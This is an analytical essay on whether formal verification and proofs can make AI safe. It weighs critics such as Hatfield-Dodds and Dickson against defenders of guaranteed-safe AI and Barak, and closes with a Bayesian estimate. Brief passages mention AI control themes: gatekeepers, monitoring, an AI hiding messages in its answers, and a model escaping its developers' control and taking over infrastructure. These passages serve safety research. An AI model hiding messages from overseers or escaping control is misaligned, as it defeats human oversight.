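In 2019, participants in another discussion debated whether powerful AI requires "proof-level guarantees". One thought learning theory was far more applicable to safety than the experimental side of machine learning. Another treated theory and verification as separate tasks, and wanted a mathematical theory of AI and, ideally, formal verification that a theorem holds for the code that is actually running.

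A third participant suspected that formal verification of AI had gone out of fashion because people's ability to prove anything useful about machine learning algorithms had fallen far behind what the algorithms could do. This comes closest to a report that people drew the inference, but the participant was only speculating about other people's reasons, and "algorithms" could mean training procedures, trained networks or both.

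Someone in the same discussion quoted a passage by a writer who wanted to be able to make precise statements about a future AI. The example in the passage has two parts:

- Training with a certain loss will only ever reach networks in a particular region of the space of possible weights.
- No network in that region would work out how to kill the programmer.

The first part is a prediction about a learning process, while the second is a claim about a set of fixed models. If nobody can establish the prediction, the guarantee fails no matter how good the verifiers are, so the skeptical inference is correct for guarantees of this kind. An engineer could do without the prediction by waiting for training to finish and checking the resulting network, if a tool exists that can check it. That wouldn't help if the network could do harm during training, which is one reason to want the prediction.

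The person who started the 2019 discussion doubted that proofs were practical because concepts like deception have clear extreme cases and unclear borderline ones. A tester can reliably recognize an extreme case, but a proof needs a definition that handles every case. This objection is about specifications, so it would remain even if theorists could predict exactly what training produces.

A later forum post again proposed proofs about training. Its author hoped for theorems that would help developers design training environments that select for safe models. A commenter replied with a story about a team that proves its training plan safe using differential equations, which treat training as a smooth path. Real training moves in steps, and at a point where the loss slopes down in two directions, the steps take the network in one direction when the equations predicted the other. In the story,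 everyone dies. The author replied that careful theorists would choose assumptions that fit reality and test them along the way. That's reasonable advice, but it implies that a proof about training, unlike a direct check of the finished network, is only as good as its description of training.

### What the critics of verification argue

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly chosen inputs and has about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but gives three arguments against what he sees as exaggerated claims for it.

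He first argues that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact prove nothing about the real program. The argument about size concerns fixed models and fits the competition results, in which the largest network had 138 million weights. The argument about rounding is too strong as an objection to verification in general, since some verifiers allow for rounding, though this loosens their bounds.

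He next argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent that time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Defenders' replies to this work best when few parts of the world model are learned.

Finally, he considers using AI to write verified software *instead of* building generally capable AI. He supports writing the software but doubts that it would outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People would still have to deal with the risks of using learned systems for the remaining tasks.

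This last argument draws on the history of AI, as Woodside and Aschenbrenner did, but it supports the conclusion that people will keep using systems nobody has verified. That can be true even if verification is feasible. A forum commenter gave a commercial example, from cryptocurrency, that is also about what people choose to use. Ethereum's developers moved fast, and its users lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hacks and security failures. A splinter group founded Cardano, a rival designed to be friendly to formal verification, but it failed to overtake Ethereum. The commenter acknowledged that Ethereum may have won simply because it was first.

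Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI largely accept the argument about size. Steve Omohundro, responding to the talk, agreed that bounding the behavior of transformers layer by layer was unlikely to be practical, and said this was why he favored a gatekeeper. According to their main written defense, the proposals don't try to prove things about large AI models. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about world models, specifications and how much useful work such a system could do.

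### Two meanings of "vacuous"

Hatfield-Dodds called the hope for "non-vacuous" (informative) overapproximations "risible". He was not referring to the failed bounds in learning theory, though readers who know the word from that field might think so.

A bound of 1,360 percent is true of every classifier, so no specification could make it useful. An overapproximation is vacuous if it allows for so much that the verifier can't prove anything worthwhile, and whether it does depends on the specification.

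Suppose a specification requires a greenhouse to stay below 40 degrees. A world model that guarantees only that the temperature will stay below 50 can't show that the greenhouse meets this specification, although it could if the limit were 60. A model that guarantees only a temperature below 5,000 degrees would be correct for any greenhouse but too imprecise to be useful.

Both statements are true but uninformative, for different reasons. The bound is loose because it has to cover a vast number of networks that training might have produced, while the greenhouse model is loose because we know too little about the heater, the sun and the glass. Compressing a neural network can tighten the bound, but it adds no information about the greenhouse. So even if generalization theory had succeeded completely, Hatfield-Dodds could still be right that nobody will find informative overapproximations of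 complicated surroundings.

In his comment, he also accuses advocates of changing the subject. They describe closed, well-understood settings when they argue that the approach is feasible, but say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He acknowledges that these claims often come from different people. His complaint is fair about how some people have promoted the proposals, but it too is unrelated to learning theory.

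### Mars landers and human bodies

Andrew Dickson's longer critique, published in 2024, begins with a successful use of formal verification. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it proved nothing about the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20 percent of the total risk of failure to software, which implies that perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk in place.

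Dickson then argued that the most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. He wrote that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one simplified cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect simulation would need the body's starting state as input. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. The effects of misinformation are even harder to simulate, because someone might post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and nobody knows in advance whose minds the simulation would have to include.

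Dickson also raised a practical difficulty. If a DNA synthesizer comes with a proof that it can't make anything dangerous, a buyer can check the proof but also has to establish that the machine is the one the proof describes, with no altered circuits or hidden parts. The same goes for a chatbot that runs on a company's computers. He concluded that proofs about physical systems would have to come with continual inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

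His premises are about physics, biology, missing data and hardware. They don't depend on how networks generalize, and they would apply equally to a gatekeeper that checked a human engineer's work.

Dickson also argued from the track record of verification. A proof that a drone can't hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were remotely practical, people should be able to name several. He could find none for any system operating in the physical world. This is a better kind of induction than arguing from deep learning theory, because it relies on the history of verification itself.

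The argument has two weaknesses. A commenter pointed out that Dickson often attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. Preventing a machine from making certain known pathogens, for example, doesn't require simulating a body. The record also dates from a time when proofs took years of expert labor, and AI has since made some of them much less work.

The second weakness is less serious than it looks. Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems but doubted that it would soon help model the world or write specifications. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries are mostly a success at proving theorems, where he expected AI to help. The specifications came from tests that people had already written, and the software's environment was a processor and an operating system.

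### The defenders' list of objections

The written defense sorts the objections its author had met into six groups:

- The world model won't be good enough.
- The guarantees won't be good enough.
- The safety specifications won't be good enough.
- The approach doesn't address the most serious risks.
- AI won't help with the work, or won't help soon enough.
- Other people won't be able to check that a proof applies to the system in front of them.

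No group of replies relies on the failure of generalization theory. The replies about guarantees address how far into the future a proof can extend and whether an AI could hide messages in its answers.

The closest thing to the pessimistic argument appears in a brief reply about the *bitter lesson*, computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten those that rely on knowledge people build in by hand. Some people take this to mean that anything based on symbols and logic is doomed. The defense's answer is that the lesson favors learning and search, and that AI that writes models and proofs uses both.

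The answer has held up well for proofs. It's less convincing for hand-written world models, because that sort of built-in knowledge has tended to lose out, usually by performing worse. But for a gatekeeper, people may prefer a world model they can read to one that predicts slightly better.

### More recent views

Hatfield-Dodds works at Anthropic, though he gave his talk in a personal capacity. Boaz Barak of Harvard and OpenAI, also writing for himself, has argued almost the reverse of the pessimistic inference. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), he disputes the claim that people can't guarantee the safety of systems they don't understand. He argues that people already manage corporations and large software applications without fully understanding them, by making sure that they meet specifications, regulations and contracts. He wants AI to comply with detailed specifications as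 reliably as the stakes require, but says that nobody yet knows how to do this.

Barak does not promise mathematical proof. He defines alignment partly as doing the right thing in situations unlike the training data, so his goal depends on good generalization unless something else catches the mistakes. He suggests that safety may require using more computing power to monitor AI systems than to run them. The analogy with corporations is also limited, because courts can punish a company that breaks a contract.

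He does make one inference from a track record. He expects future AI to be largely a scaled-up version of today's, so he doubts that safety methods will work on it if they show no signs of working on current models. This test is reasonable and applies to each method separately. A verifier that makes no progress on current networks would fail it, but the failure of generalization bounds wouldn't count against the verifier.

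Much of the recent interest in formal methods for AI does not concern what models have learned. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes research into whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* makes a similar case for other infrastructure, such as the power grid. Protecting the grid more thoroughly than ordinary threats would justify might make it harder for a model that had escaped its developers' control to take over.

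*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project involving Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, with funding from ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. The project focuses on the software that runs a language model for its users. To save time and memory, this software takes shortcuts such as processing many requests together and reusing work when prompts begin with the same text. The Keystone team wants a machine-checked proof that the software still computes the intended function with these shortcuts.

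Such a proof would hold whether that function was helpful or dangerous, so it requires no assumption about what training produced. ARIA's call for proposals states the general principle as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". People who fund this work probably don't think all proofs about AI are hopeless, but they could consistently think that nobody will ever prove much about a chatbot's character.

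### What people didn't write down

We can't tell from these texts how common the inference was. Researchers who lose interest in a subject seldom publish their reasons, and a funder who turns down a mathematical proposal may never explain why to anyone outside the organization. Most of the discussions above also took place on a few forums whose users were unusually interested in proofs.

Asking people directly can also mislead. The person who opened the 2019 discussion had a general impression from conversations that many people thought catastrophe was nearly inevitable without proofs. Some said they did when asked, but on further questioning they turned out to believe instead that building powerful AI without proofs would be irresponsible.

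Surveys have a similar problem. ThomasW, discussing a 2016 survey of AI researchers, warned that asking whether an argument points to an important problem is quite different from asking whether people should work on that problem now. He noted that more than 60 percent of respondents gave the problem a low priority at the time. A useful survey on verification would have to ask separately about predicting the results of training, checking a trained network and checking an output. A question about whether "theory" or "guarantees" are promising would combine all three.

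### How much should a failed theory count?

The inference might still be reasonable as induction, even if few people made it in writing. One mathematical approach to neural networks failed, so perhaps another will. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the first failure should lower someone's confidence in the second approach.

Suppose that, before learning how generalization theory turned out, someone thought there was a 30 percent chance that verifying AI behavior is feasible. Let *a* be the probability that the theory would fail if verification is feasible, and *b* the probability that it would fail if verification is infeasible. After the failure, the chance that verification is feasible is:

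> 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

If *b* is 0.9, the answer depends heavily on *a*. All the numbers here are invented.

| Chance the theory fails if verification is feasible (a) | Chance that verification is feasible, after the failure |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 12.5% |

At 0.8, the failure barely changes the estimate, because it was likely whether or not verification was feasible. At 0.3, it cuts the estimate by more than half, to about one in eight, which is still far too high to conclude that verification is impossible.

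There are good reasons to choose a figure near 0.8. Theorists had to allow for many networks that training might have produced, whereas a verifier can read the weights of the one it did produce. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues' impossibility theorem also shows that some of the failure was unavoidable. That theorem holds whether or not verification is feasible, so the lack of a uniformly tight bound is not evidence for or against feasibility.

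A figure near 0.3 would make sense for someone who thinks both tasks require the same missing thing, a short description of what large networks compute. If verification were feasible, such descriptions would probably exist, and theorists would have had a better chance of finding them and predicting how networks behave. This person should therefore be fairly surprised if the theory failed even though verification was feasible.

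The right figure therefore depends on what someone wants to verify. A certificate attached to an answer doesn't require a description of the network that produced the answer, so *a* should be close to *b*. A proof that a chatbot will never deceive its users may well require one, so a figure near 0.3 is defensible there. The starting estimate of 30 percent should also depend on what is being verified. It is no longer needed for the aircraft networks in the verification competition, because tools have settled all 186 problems.

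Counting each failed bound separately would be a mistake. If someone lists five failed measures of complexity and applies the rule five times, the estimate falls from 30 to 19 percent with *a* at 0.8, and to about 0.2 percent with *a* at 0.3. These calculations assume that the failures were independent, but several of the measures failed because they ignored the data, so the fifth failure was much less informative than the first.

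Direct evidence about verification can easily outweigh all this. Suppose a verification project is four times as likely to succeed if the relevant kind of verification is feasible as if it isn't. A success would then raise an estimated probability of feasibility from 28 percent to 60, or from 12.5 percent to 36. But the project has to test the relevant kind of verification. Proofs about software libraries are strong evidence that AI can prove things about other software, but weak evidence that anyone can prove a chatbot honest.

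Direct evidence can also favor the skeptic. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool failed to settle 77 of 200 problems about transformers with only about 70,000 weights. Language models in everyday use are many thousands of times larger. Someone who doubts that people will soon prove broad claims about those models can cite this result without mentioning generalization theory.
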